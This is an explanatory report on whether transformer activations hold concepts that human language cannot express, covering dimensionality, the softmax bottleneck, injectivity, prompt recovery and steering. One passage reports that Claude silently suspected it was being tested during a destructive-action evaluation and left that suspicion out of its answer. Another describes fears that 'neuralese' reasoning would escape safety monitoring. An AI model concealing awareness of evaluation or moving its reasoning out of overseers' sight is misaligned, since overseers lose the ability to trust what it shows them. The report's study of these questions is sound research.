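# Does a Transformer's Residual Stream Hold Concepts That Human Language Cannot Express?

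## What is the residual stream, and what is being claimed about it?

The residual stream is a list of numbers that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, keeps for each piece of text it processes. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it, and the final list determines how likely each possible next word is. The list is often thousands of numbers long, while the output at each step is a single word or part of one. Some writers infer from this difference that a model's internal states hold ideas too rich for human language. That inference combines several claims that need different evidence, and one could be true of a model without the others being true.

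### How a prompt becomes a prediction

Before a model can continue the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a program splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, word fragments or single characters (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Common English words usually get a token each, so this prompt comes to about eleven. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often around 100,000, and a table with one row of numbers for each. It looks up the row for each token in the prompt. That row is the token's embedding, and it is a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. Eleven tokens give eleven vectors, all of the same length d. The numbers are set during training, when an algorithm adjusts them repeatedly so that the model predicts text better.

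The embedding is the first state of the residual stream at its position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put d in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones. At this stage the vector for "is" carries little beyond the fact that the token is "is". A model that stopped here would do badly, because no information about legs or webs could reach the last position. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

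Attention layers solve this problem. For each position, an attention layer computes weights over that position and the ones before it, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the mixture to the residual stream at the current position. In the example, attention can bring information from "legs", "spins" and "webs" to the position of "is". Next, a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It passes the position's vector through many simple units and adds the resulting vector to the original.

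This pair of layers then repeats, 96 times in the case of GPT-3. After L repetitions the residual stream at one position is simply a sum:

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here e is the embedding, each a is a vector that an attention layer added, and each m is one that a feed-forward layer added. The stream itself does no processing. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, apparently to free up space in the stream.

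In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A model as deep as GPT-3 produces about a thousand activations for this short prompt.

The last step turns numbers back into text. The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final activation at the last position by this matrix to get a score for each token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. In Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's top token for this prompt was "8", and it became "6" when the researchers swapped the internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant".

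*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows part of this process in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. It uses a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", and applies the unembedding matrix at intermediate layers, as though the remaining layers added nothing. Lower layers gave bland continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. This method can miss information in earlier layers, because the unembedding matrix fits the format of the last layer and earlier layers use a somewhat different one. With a correction for that difference, "spiders" already appeared at layer 21.

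### Directions, steering and variance explained

An activation of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is where an arrow points, whatever its length. Directions matter more than the individual numbers. Elhage and colleagues note that if one rotated the whole space and adjusted the layers to match, every number in every activation would change, but the model would behave exactly as before. The arrows would also keep their positions relative to one another. *J-Space* describes the role of directions more cautiously than most papers, saying that in many experiments information about a concept behaves approximately like a direction.

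The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction of length 1. To compute it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose d = 3, to keep the arithmetic short, and the activation is h = (3, 1, −2). Suppose also that the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, stands for "this text is about spiders". The dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 2.6. A larger value would mean more of the property.

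Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to an activation while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, and observing how the output changes. With α = 2, the activation in the example becomes (4.2, 2.6, −2), and its dot product with v rises from 2.6 to 4.6. Suppose a second direction, w = (0.8, −0.6, 0), represents an unrelated property. Its dot product with v is zero, so the two directions are perpendicular, and its dot product with the activation is 1.8 both before and after steering. A model can therefore change one property without disturbing the other. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the directions hardly need to be exactly perpendicular. Two random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in size, so the same steering would change the activation's dot product with an unrelated direction by only about 0.03.

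Researchers often use two tools to find directions. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a labelled property, such as the language of a text, from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of those directions.

When a method rebuilds activations from something simpler, researchers usually grade it by variance explained. If ĥ is the rebuilt version of h and h̄ is the average activation, the measure is

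1 − (sum of |h − ĥ|²) / (sum of |h − h̄|²)

with both sums running over many activations. A method that returned the average every time would score 0, and a perfect one 1. The number is easy to misread. It counts squared distance, and a large distance need not matter to anything the model does later, nor a small one be harmless. *J-Space* warns against treating variance as an amount of information, and with reason: in Anthropic's experiments a part of the activation with only 6–7% of a concept's variance had most of the effect on what the model reported. "90% of variance explained" therefore does not mean that 90% of the content has been understood, and the missing tenth is not necessarily a store of ineffable ideas.

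### "Neuralese" and the people who talk about it

The word for this supposed inner language, "neuralese", is older than the current debate. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, used it for the messages that artificial agents learn to send each other when training leaves them free to invent a code. In one game, two cars that could not see each other had to cross an intersection without colliding, and they managed it by exchanging vectors. The paper's main point was that these vectors could be translated, even though they looked nothing like language. It treats a vector and an English phrase as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world, and it translates a vector by finding the phrase whose effect on those beliefs is closest.

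The word "neuralese" reached a much wider public through *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the near future of AI. The scenario uses it for a design in which a model feeds its residual stream back into its own early layers instead of writing notes, "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information" than a token would. It chose the name because such vectors are "likely quite difficult for humans to interpret". *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described neuralese as a pre-symbolic language and asked whether it was the same as "mentalese", the inner language in which some philosophers suppose that people think.

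The matter became a public controversy in September 2026. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) reports that safety researchers, who rely on reading the notes that models write while they reason, were alarmed by a news report that OpenAI's Astra model loops some of its computation. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and the company denied that Astra was a neuralese model. During the controversy, Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* expressed the popular claim that "language is slower and shallower than thought". It describes a model as passing delicate and subtle ideas between layers, then having to squeeze them into letters before it can go on.

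Most of this argument is about whether a model should loop vectors back or write tokens. What the vectors contain is a separate question, and it applies to any transformer, since all transformers pass vectors from layer to layer. The careful versions of the claim are modest. *AI 2027* predicts that the vectors will be hard to read, and even imagines researchers asking the model to translate them. Astral Codex Ten writes that we do not know how to read them, which was somewhat too strong, because in May of that year Anthropic had published a method for turning activations into text. Neither source argues that translation is impossible.

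### Four claims in one

The least controversial reading, the *storage claim*, is that one activation can carry more information than the next token the model outputs. Similarly, a doctor who looks at a scan and says "benign" has taken in far more than that word. To support the claim, researchers only need to recover from a single activation several facts that the next token does not reveal, such as that the animal is a spider when the output is "8". The claim would fail for a given model if they could recover nothing from its activations beyond the next token. Even clear evidence for the storage claim would not show whether a paragraph could have carried the same information.

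The *unspoken-content claim* is that a model's activations hold information that the model does not state, or cannot state when asked. To support the first version, researchers must find the information in the activations and show that it is missing from the transcript. To support the second, stronger version, they must also ask the model for the information directly and get a wrong answer or none. A probe alone is weak evidence for either version, because it can detect information that plays no part in the model's computation. Steering helps to settle whether the model uses that information. The stronger version would be false if models, when asked, reliably reported whatever these methods found.

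Before two chemists coined "petrichor" in 1964, English had no word for the smell of rain on dry ground, though people recognised it and could describe it in a phrase. The *unnamed-concept claim* is that activations hold concepts for which people similarly have no existing word. Good evidence would be a feature that a model uses consistently, that matches no established term, and that people can learn from examples to apply to new cases. The claim would lose support if apparently nameless features kept turning out to be familiar concepts with poor labels, or accidents of the method that found them.

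Only the *inexpressibility claim* matches what the popular phrase suggests, that activations hold content no text of any length could convey. The usual human comparison is explaining red to someone blind from birth. An example from Andreas and colleagues shows how much this differs from merely lacking a word. They imagine a language that can say only "few" or "many" about the sides of a shape. A speaker who wants to pick out a hexagon has to say "many", and the listener may choose the wrong shape. English speakers without the word "hexagon" could still say "a shape with six sides". A missing word prevents people from expressing an idea only when they can't convey it with other words.

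This makes the inexpressibility claim hard to support by experiment. A bad translation of an activation may only mean that the translator is weak or the text too short. The evidence would be stronger if the part lost in translation affected the model's behaviour and did not shrink as descriptions grew longer and translators improved. The claim is easier to refute for a particular activation. A researcher can write a text, rebuild the activation from the text alone, put it back into the model, and check that the model carries on as before. The result also depends on what "convey" means. A printout of all d numbers is a text, and a machine could rebuild the activation from it, but no human reader would understand it.

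Content that no text could convey would also have no name, and the model could not state it. The reverse does not follow, though people often infer it, and a model's failure to state something is especially weak evidence that language cannot express it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model continued a passage with lines of fixed width and broke its own lines at about the right column. To do so it needed some measure of line length, yet it wrote no number. When the researchers asked for the length, it answered "46" for one such passage, and its answers were nearly always right across eleven passages. The model had not stated the length earlier because the task did not call for it, and two digits were enough to express it.

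A suspicion of being tested is just as easy to put into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but in 16% of cases the text that Anthropic's method produced from its activations showed signs of that suspicion. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and less than 1% on ordinary conversations. In another test, the method returned the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The method's output sometimes includes made-up details, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the line lengths, which anyone can check by counting. But if the readings are right, Claude had a suspicion that it left out of its answer and that ordinary English can express.

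## Does the residual stream have more dimensions than language?

The answer depends on what one counts. An activation can hold thousands of times as many bits as a single token. But a vocabulary has many more entries than an activation has numbers, and the activations that ordinary text produces seem to vary in only a few dozen independent ways, or fewer, at any one point.

### How many bits fit in one activation

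*AI 2027* makes the case for the residual stream with a short calculation. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 of them. That is roughly the size of one number in the 16-bit format that the scenario assumes. For a model with d = 4,096, a common width, the comparison is

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, and 65,536 / 16.6 ≈ 3,950 tokens.

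Both figures are upper limits. A token carries 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 tokens are equally likely, and a token that the model expected with a probability of one half carries one bit. The 65,536 bits depend on the storage format, and using 32 bits for each number would double the total without changing what the model has learned.

The calculation also compares a whole vector with a single token, but people can use many tokens to express an idea. At about three-quarters of an English word per token, 3,950 tokens come to nearly 3,000 words. So even if every bit in the activation were meaningful, a long article could hold as many bits. The calculation supports the storage claim but not the inexpressibility claim, which is about texts of any length.

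*AI 2027* makes a narrower point. Attention lets a model keep using its earlier computations after it writes a token, but the model can send the result of a late layer back to an early layer only by writing a token and reading it in again. The 16.6 bits are the capacity of that route alone. A wider route might help with long chains of reasoning, but that is a question about performance, and the bit count alone is not enough to answer it.

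### A vocabulary wider than the stream

At the output, the model gives each token v a score, or logit, z_v = w_v · h, where w_v is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and h is the final activation, which most models rescale first. With d = 4,096, the model computes 100,000 scores from only 4,096 numbers, so it cannot set them all independently.

A tiny model shows how having too few dimensions limits predictions. Suppose d = 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens, with the rows "cat" = (1, 0), "dog" = (0, 1), "sun" = (1, 1) and "tax" = (0, 0). If h = (a, b), the scores are a, b, a + b and 0. The softmax function makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score, so in every context the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" multiply to the same number as those of "sun" and "tax". After "My favourite pet is a", a good model might give "cat" and "dog" 50% each. This one can't, because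 the probabilities of "sun" and "tax" would both have to be zero, yet multiply to 0.25. Other rows would allow this prediction, but with only two dimensions for four tokens, they would rule out others.

The general argument uses the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that are not weighted sums of other rows. Take n contexts, write their final activations as the rows of an n × d matrix H, and let W be the unembedding matrix, with V rows for V tokens. All the scores together form the matrix

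L = H Wᵀ

A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of L is at most d. To turn scores into log-probabilities, softmax subtracts one constant from each row:

log p(v | context i) = L_iv − c_i, where c_i = log Σ_u exp(L_iu)

Subtracting the constants can raise the rank by at most one, to d + 1. If a language's true log-probabilities form a matrix of rank higher than d + 1, no setting of the model's weights can reproduce them exactly. Yang and colleagues called this limit the "softmax bottleneck" in 2018 and suspected that natural language exceeds it. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) points out that the argument also covers a language with infinitely many contexts, because one can apply it to a finite subset of them.

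The model produces far more token scores than there are numbers in h, the final residual stream vector. Someone who had all the scores and the unembedding matrix could therefore normally solve for the rescaled h, so the scores preserve nearly all of the final vector. Much more information is lost afterwards, when the model picks one token and drops the other scores.

### Does the bottleneck limit real models?

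*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that the bottleneck partly restricts what models can express in practice, but one of the papers it cites for this mostly supports the opposite conclusion. In *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) proved that even a random unembedding matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens, and their tests on random and trained matrices supported this result. They also derived a maximum number of probabilities that any such matrix can specify, so the bottleneck does impose a limit, but it seems to affect mainly unlikely tokens.

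Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that even two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, however large the vocabulary. Suppose the rows for all tokens lie at different points on a circle. If h points at the row for "eight", then "eight" gets the highest score, and making h longer raises its probability from 1/V towards 1. But the other probabilities depend on where their tokens lie on the circle, so the second most likely token might be a neighbour that makes no sense.

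These proofs don't show what real text requires. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested this with Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. Izzo counted how often each token followed each of about 84,000 strings from that text. Izzo then measured how well a matrix of scores with rank 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, could match those frequencies if rank were the only constraint. The matrix matched them far better than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters.

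On this sample, the bottleneck explains little of the models' error, and the 2018 suspicion looks wrong. But the sample is small next to the roughly 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes in training. Izzo notes that the strings occur about 254 billion times in total, but repeated occurrences only make the frequencies more precise and do not add new contexts for the matrix to fit. It is an open question whether a much larger set of contexts would still fit in so few dimensions.

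The bottleneck may do more harm during training. After each prediction, the training algorithm computes a correction for every score and sends it back through the unembedding matrix, which reduces V numbers to d. In five families of models, Godey and Artzi found that this step removed 95–99% of the correction, measured by its length as a vector. They also trained eight models with about two billion parameters, varying the rank of the output layer from 32 to 4,096 and keeping the other layers the same. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss about 16 times faster.

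In another of their experiments, every text consisted of one repeated symbol. A model with d = 576 had more than enough dimensions to express this rule, but it failed to learn it properly once the vocabulary grew to 131,072 symbols. Such cases are failures of learning, not evidence that a trained model holds ideas it cannot put into tokens.

All these results concern the next token. An activation can also affect much later tokens through attention, so a limit on next-token scores does not limit everything an activation holds. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, therefore studied a larger matrix. Each row is the beginning of a text, each column is a possible continuation plus a token that might follow it, and each entry is the model's score for that token. The softmax bottleneck does not force this matrix to have low rank.

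With up to 10,000 beginnings and as many continuations, they found that matrices of low rank approximated it well. Their evidence came partly from singular values, which give the sizes of a matrix's independent components, from largest to smallest. In OLMo-7B, an open model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). When singular values fall faster than i^(−1/2), as these do, some fixed rank is enough for any given accuracy, however large the matrix becomes. A slower decline would require the rank to grow with the matrix. The exponent for a smaller OLMo model before training was only 0.374, so the structure comes from learning.

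A fixed rank can still be large, however. If an infinite matrix followed the 0.536 law exactly, capturing 90% of its squared size would take a rank in the tens of trillions. A more practical result is that approximations with ranks between 5 and 500 tracked OLMo's actual predictions, with an error that fell steadily as the rank rose. This suggests that a fairly compact summary of a text's beginning can predict much of what the model will do next, but it does not give a single number for the dimension of language.

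### How many dimensions do activations use?

A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is two. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) describes intrinsic dimension as the number of independent features needed to describe data locally with minimal loss of information. For activations, this is the number of independent ways an activation can change a little and still look like one that text would produce.

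Researchers estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points. If points spread evenly through a small region with D dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of any one of them grows as r^D. Let r₁ be the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to its second nearest, and μ = r₂/r₁. The ratio μ then exceeds a value x with probability x^(−D), so half of the ratios should exceed 2^(1/D). That is 1.41 on a sheet of paper, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.0002 in 4,096. In other words, the more dimensions the points fill, the more alike are the distances to a point's closest neighbours. For N points, the best estimate is

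D = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

Very small distances may reflect noise, so Cheng and colleagues used a version based on more distant neighbours, typically comparing the distance to the 32nd with the distance to the 64th. They also checked that the estimate stayed stable over a range of distances. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related formula that averages over the 20 nearest neighbours.

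Cheng and colleagues studied five open models, OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, each with 32 layers and d = 4,096. They drew 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three datasets: novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a mixed collection of text. For every passage, they recorded the activation at the last token after each layer. The intrinsic dimension of these activations was of the order of ten in all five models, hundreds of times smaller than d.

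The dimension also changed from layer to layer. In four models it began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly come down by layer 20. In OPT it was high from about layer 17 to layer 23. Every model had another peak near the end, which was lower than the first except in OLMo. The first peak seems to reflect the processing of language, since it was absent before training and developed gradually in Pythia during training. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of the datasets, the dimension stayed low in all layers. Around the first peak, probes became good at detecting errors of grammar and meaning, and worse at detecting which words a passage contained.

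Other researchers have found similar intrinsic dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models, although d ranged from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values from 5 to 38 in models with d between 768 and 4,096. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also finds a peak in the middle layers, using longer passages and models with d above 3,500. A wider residual stream does not seem to bring a proportionally higher intrinsic dimension.

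A model can still have many more than twenty or so ideas, because intrinsic dimension is local, meaning it describes how activations vary near a given point. Activations for passages about spiders might vary in twenty ways, and activations for passages about tax law in twenty different ways. The estimates are also coarse. In 20 dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbours requires about a million (2²⁰) times as many passages, so a sample of 10,000 cannot reveal much fine detail.

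Counting perpendicular directions gives a larger number than measuring intrinsic dimension. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, ran the abstracts of scientific papers from six fields through 11 models. For each field, they counted the perpendicular directions needed to account for 90% of the variance among activations. The count was often less than 10% of d, or up to about 400 when d = 4,096. This is consistent with an intrinsic dimension of 20, because a curved shape can extend in more directions than its intrinsic dimension. For example, one number locates a point on a coiled wire, but the coil extends in three perpendicular directions.

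The activations varied at least slightly along all d directions, so the remaining ones were not empty. Saglam and colleagues suggest that the large components may show that an abstract is about physics, and the small ones whether it is about fluid dynamics or condensed matter. They did not test this, but it fits Anthropic's finding that a low-variance part of an activation can matter most. A vector can also hold more features than it has dimensions if the features are packed closely together.

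Some of these counts also depend on the choice of coordinates, a problem that *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) examines. If an engineer multiplies one entry of the vector that enters the unembedding matrix by ten and divides the matching column of the matrix by ten, every score stays the same, so the model behaves as before. But that entry now has a hundred times its former variance, so the number of directions that account for 90% of the total variance may change, even though the rank of the scores does not. According to the paper, the various measures of dimension also describe different properties and need not agree.

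### The dimension of text itself

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024), in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, tried to measure the dimension of text more directly. They ran books through language models, mainly the largest GPT-2, and treated the model's probabilities for the next word at each position as one point. If p and q are two such lists of probabilities, the distance between them is

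2 arccos(Σ_w √(p(w) q(w)))

which is zero when the lists are identical. The researchers then counted the pairs of positions closer than some distance ε. If that count grows as ε^ν, the correlation dimension is ν.

Across 144 books, the correlation dimension averaged around 6.5, with 5.84 for German, 6.39 for English, 6.81 for Chinese and 7.30 for Japanese. Du and Tanaka-Ishii interpret this to mean that halving the distance at which two contexts count as the same gives about 2^6.5, or 90, times as many distinct contexts. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the value settles near 6.5 as models get better at predicting text, and is about 5 for programming languages.

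The residual stream's d of 4,096 is the number of coordinates available, while 6.5 describes how points spread within a space, so comparing them doesn't show that the residual stream is hundreds of times richer than language. The counterpart to d is the dimension of the space of next-word probabilities, which is one less than the number of words in the vocabulary, or about 50,000 for GPT-2. The closer counterpart to 6.5 is the intrinsic dimension of activations, though the two still differ in what counts as a point and how distance is measured.

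The figure of 6.5 also depends on the method. Du and Tanaka-Ishii left out positions where one word had a probability of 50% or more. When they put those positions back for *Don Quixote*, the dimension at small distances fell below 2. They regard their figure as a lower bound in any case, because it uses probabilities for only the next word, not for everything that might follow.

Shuffling text changes the two measures in opposite directions. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, it lowered the intrinsic dimension of middle-layer activations. Putting the words of English books in random order, however, raised their correlation dimension to 13.0, about twice the original value. A higher correlation dimension therefore does not necessarily mean richer content.

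## Can a text identify every internal state?

When a model reads only text, each activation that arises in normal use can be identified by the prompt that produced it. The model computes its activations from the prompt and its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone who has both can reproduce them. This is the strongest argument against the claim that the residual stream holds concepts human language cannot express. However, it does not establish whether a person who reads the prompt would understand what an activation represents, and it does not cover activations that researchers have altered.

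### Processing cannot add information

Suppose someone rolls a four-sided die and writes "high" for a 3 or 4 and "low" for a 1 or 2. The roll has four equally likely results, so it takes two bits to specify, and the word supplies one of them. A model then turns the word into an activation of 4,096 numbers. The activation depends only on the word, so someone who studies it can at most find out which word the model was given, and can't tell a 3 from a 4.

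The general rule is the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(W; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W, on average. Let W be a fact about the world, X a text, and h an activation that the model computes from X. Since X determines h, knowing both is the same as knowing X alone, and so

I(W; X) = I(W; h) + I(W; X | h) ≥ I(W; h)

The term I(W; X | h) is the information the text would add for someone who already knew the activation, and it can't be negative. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, explains that processing can make data easier to use but cannot "create information out of thin air".

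A model's internal state also depends on its weights. The prompt about the animal that spins webs never mentions spiders, and the model supplies "spider" and "eight" from what it learned in training. The limit therefore applies to the text and the weights together. But the weights of a text-only model come from training text, a training program, some random numbers and any ratings that people gave its answers, so nearly everything such a model has learned about spiders was in some text. The limit also applies to designs that loop vectors back into the model, because the model computes those vectors from the same prompt and weights. A model that also takes in images has another source of information.

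In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied the inequality to BERT, an early Google language model. They proved that BERT's vectors cannot provide more information about a grammatical property, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb, than the sentence itself does. They therefore doubted that searching a model's vectors for such information makes sense unless researchers define how easy the information is to extract.

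The main gap in the argument is that it ignores how hard information can be to extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and that for an observer with limited power, computation can create new, usable information. For example, a list of chess moves determines whether White can force a win, but few readers could work it out. An activation that held the answer would tell most readers something they could not get from the list. A model's layers might similarly compute things that no person could derive from the prompt. But a result that is hard to compute can still be easy to describe, as "White can force a win" is, and the inexpressibility claim needs a result that resists description.

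### Does an activation preserve the whole prompt?

The inequality sets only an upper limit, and an activation could hold far less than the prompt. Many parts of a transformer do discard information when one looks at them separately. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, nevertheless proved that the model as a whole almost surely maps different prompts to different activations. If r(s) is the final activation at the last token of prompt s, then with probability one

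s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

A function with this property is called injective. Injectivity makes the term I(W; X | h) zero, so the activation holds exactly as much information as the prompt.

The theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It also assumes that every component is real-analytic, a type of smooth function that includes common activation functions such as GELU. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

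The proof uses the squared distance between two prompts' activations, which is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, and gives one prompt the activation a² and another the activation b. The activations are equal only on the curve b = a². That curve has no area, so randomly chosen values of a and b give the two prompts different activations with probability one.

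Nikolaou and colleagues needed only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts to show that the distance is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off all processing leaves two different embeddings. If they differ earlier, an attention head can be set to copy information from the first token that differs. The last part of the proof shows that training almost surely never moves the weights to a point where two prompts coincide. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume onto a set without any. The exceptions are contrived, such as a model whose designer gives two tokens identical embeddings.

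The researchers also searched directly for different prompts that produce the same activation. They ran 100,000 prompts through six models and compared about 5 billion pairs of activations without finding a match. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two activations was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, while the threshold for a match was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B. They again found no match.

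The theorem assumes infinitely precise numbers, but real computers round them. An activation of 65,536 bits can encode at most about 3,950 tokens. Longer prompts outnumber the possible activations, so some must share a final activation, although the tests suggest this is rare among ordinary texts.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theorem to each layer and measured how much rounding it takes to cause a match. In a sample drawn from 100,000 texts, there were no matches at the usual 16 bits or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 matching pairs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mainly in the deeper layers. In the hardest cases, the distance between activations per changed token also shrank as texts grew longer, which leaves less room for error.

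### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm called SipIt. It needs the activations at every token position in one layer, and it relies on each activation depending only on the tokens up to that position. Suppose the hidden prompt is "Spiders spin webs" and each word is one token. SipIt runs the model on candidate first tokens until one of them, "Spiders", reproduces the first activation. It then tries "Spiders" followed by each candidate for the second token until "Spiders spin" reproduces the second activation, and it finds "webs" the same way.

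SipIt needs at most a million attempts for a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, whereas there are about 10^94 possible prompts of that length. It uses gradients to try promising tokens first. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, including some made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour, and an earlier method recovered none of the prompts. SipIt also worked on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, where it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

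Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last activation alone is enough, in principle, to identify the whole prompt. This strongly supports the storage claim, since the next token reveals little of the prompt. They leave an efficient method for identifying the prompt from that activation alone to future work.

### Identifying an activation is not explaining it

An ISBN identifies a book without describing its contents. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a similar example about sentences. If someone assigned a different whole number to every sentence, the number would carry as much information about any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do. But it would be hard to work out from the number 48,213 whether the sentence contains a verb. BERT's vectors are more useful because simple methods can extract the information from them.

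Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem applies even to an untrained model with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues note that assigning a random vector to every sentence would also almost surely make the vectors unique. Injectivity therefore can't show that a model has concepts of any kind.

SipIt could recover the web-spinning prompt from a layer's activations, but the recovered text would not show whether the model had already worked out "spider" at that layer. Similarly, recovering a prompt from one of Anthropic's tests would not show that Claude suspected it was being tested. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. That is true of information about the prompt, but a probe may be meant to detect a conclusion that the model never drew.

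If a text conveys an activation whenever a machine with the model's weights can rebuild the activation from it, then the prompt is enough, and the inexpressibility claim is false for every activation that a text-only model produces from a prompt. But the prompt may not be enough if a person must learn from the text what the activation represents. For example, the model might group a poem with certain legal contracts because of a pattern that readers of the poem don't notice. Describing that pattern would take a different text, which researchers try to write when they translate activations into sentences.

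### Activations that no prompt produces

All possible prompts could be put in a numbered list, even with no limit on their length, but no such list could include every point in a continuous space. If activations are infinitely precise, nearly every point in their space therefore matches no prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering, which adds a vector to the activations, almost surely moves them to such points.

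Their proofs use the same method as the proof of the injectivity theorem. For a random steering vector v, the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation of any given prompt is a real-analytic function of the weights and v. This function is nonzero for some weights and v, so the probability of an exact match is zero.

Researchers usually calculate v from the model itself, however. They run it on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other:

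v = (average activation on set A) − (average activation on set B)

This v depends on the weights, so it is not independent of the activations that prompts produce. Mishra and colleagues proved that adding it still almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces, provided that the prompts vary in length and wording. However, one can choose v to create a match. If v is the activation for "ants" minus the activation for "spiders", adding v to the activation for "spiders" gives exactly the activation for "ants". If steering continues with the same v, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

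The experiments used three models with at most about a billion parameters and two kinds of steering, one that made the models refuse fewer requests and one that gave them an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time because no token in the vocabulary produced a close match to the activation. When the researchers chose the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and running the model on it produced an unsteered answer.

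The experiments also included longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of steered answers before the question. In Llama 3.2 1B, the natural activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added, even when the answers began to resemble steered answers. In another test, the model copied a steered answer word for word, but its activations still did not match the steered ones.

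These experiments suggest that steering and prompting can produce similar behaviour in different ways. The researchers could search only a tiny share of possible prompts, so an untested prompt might still come close to a steered activation. In a preliminary test, even trained input vectors, which don't have to match any tokens, failed to reproduce the steered answers, so some of the failures may be due to weak search methods.

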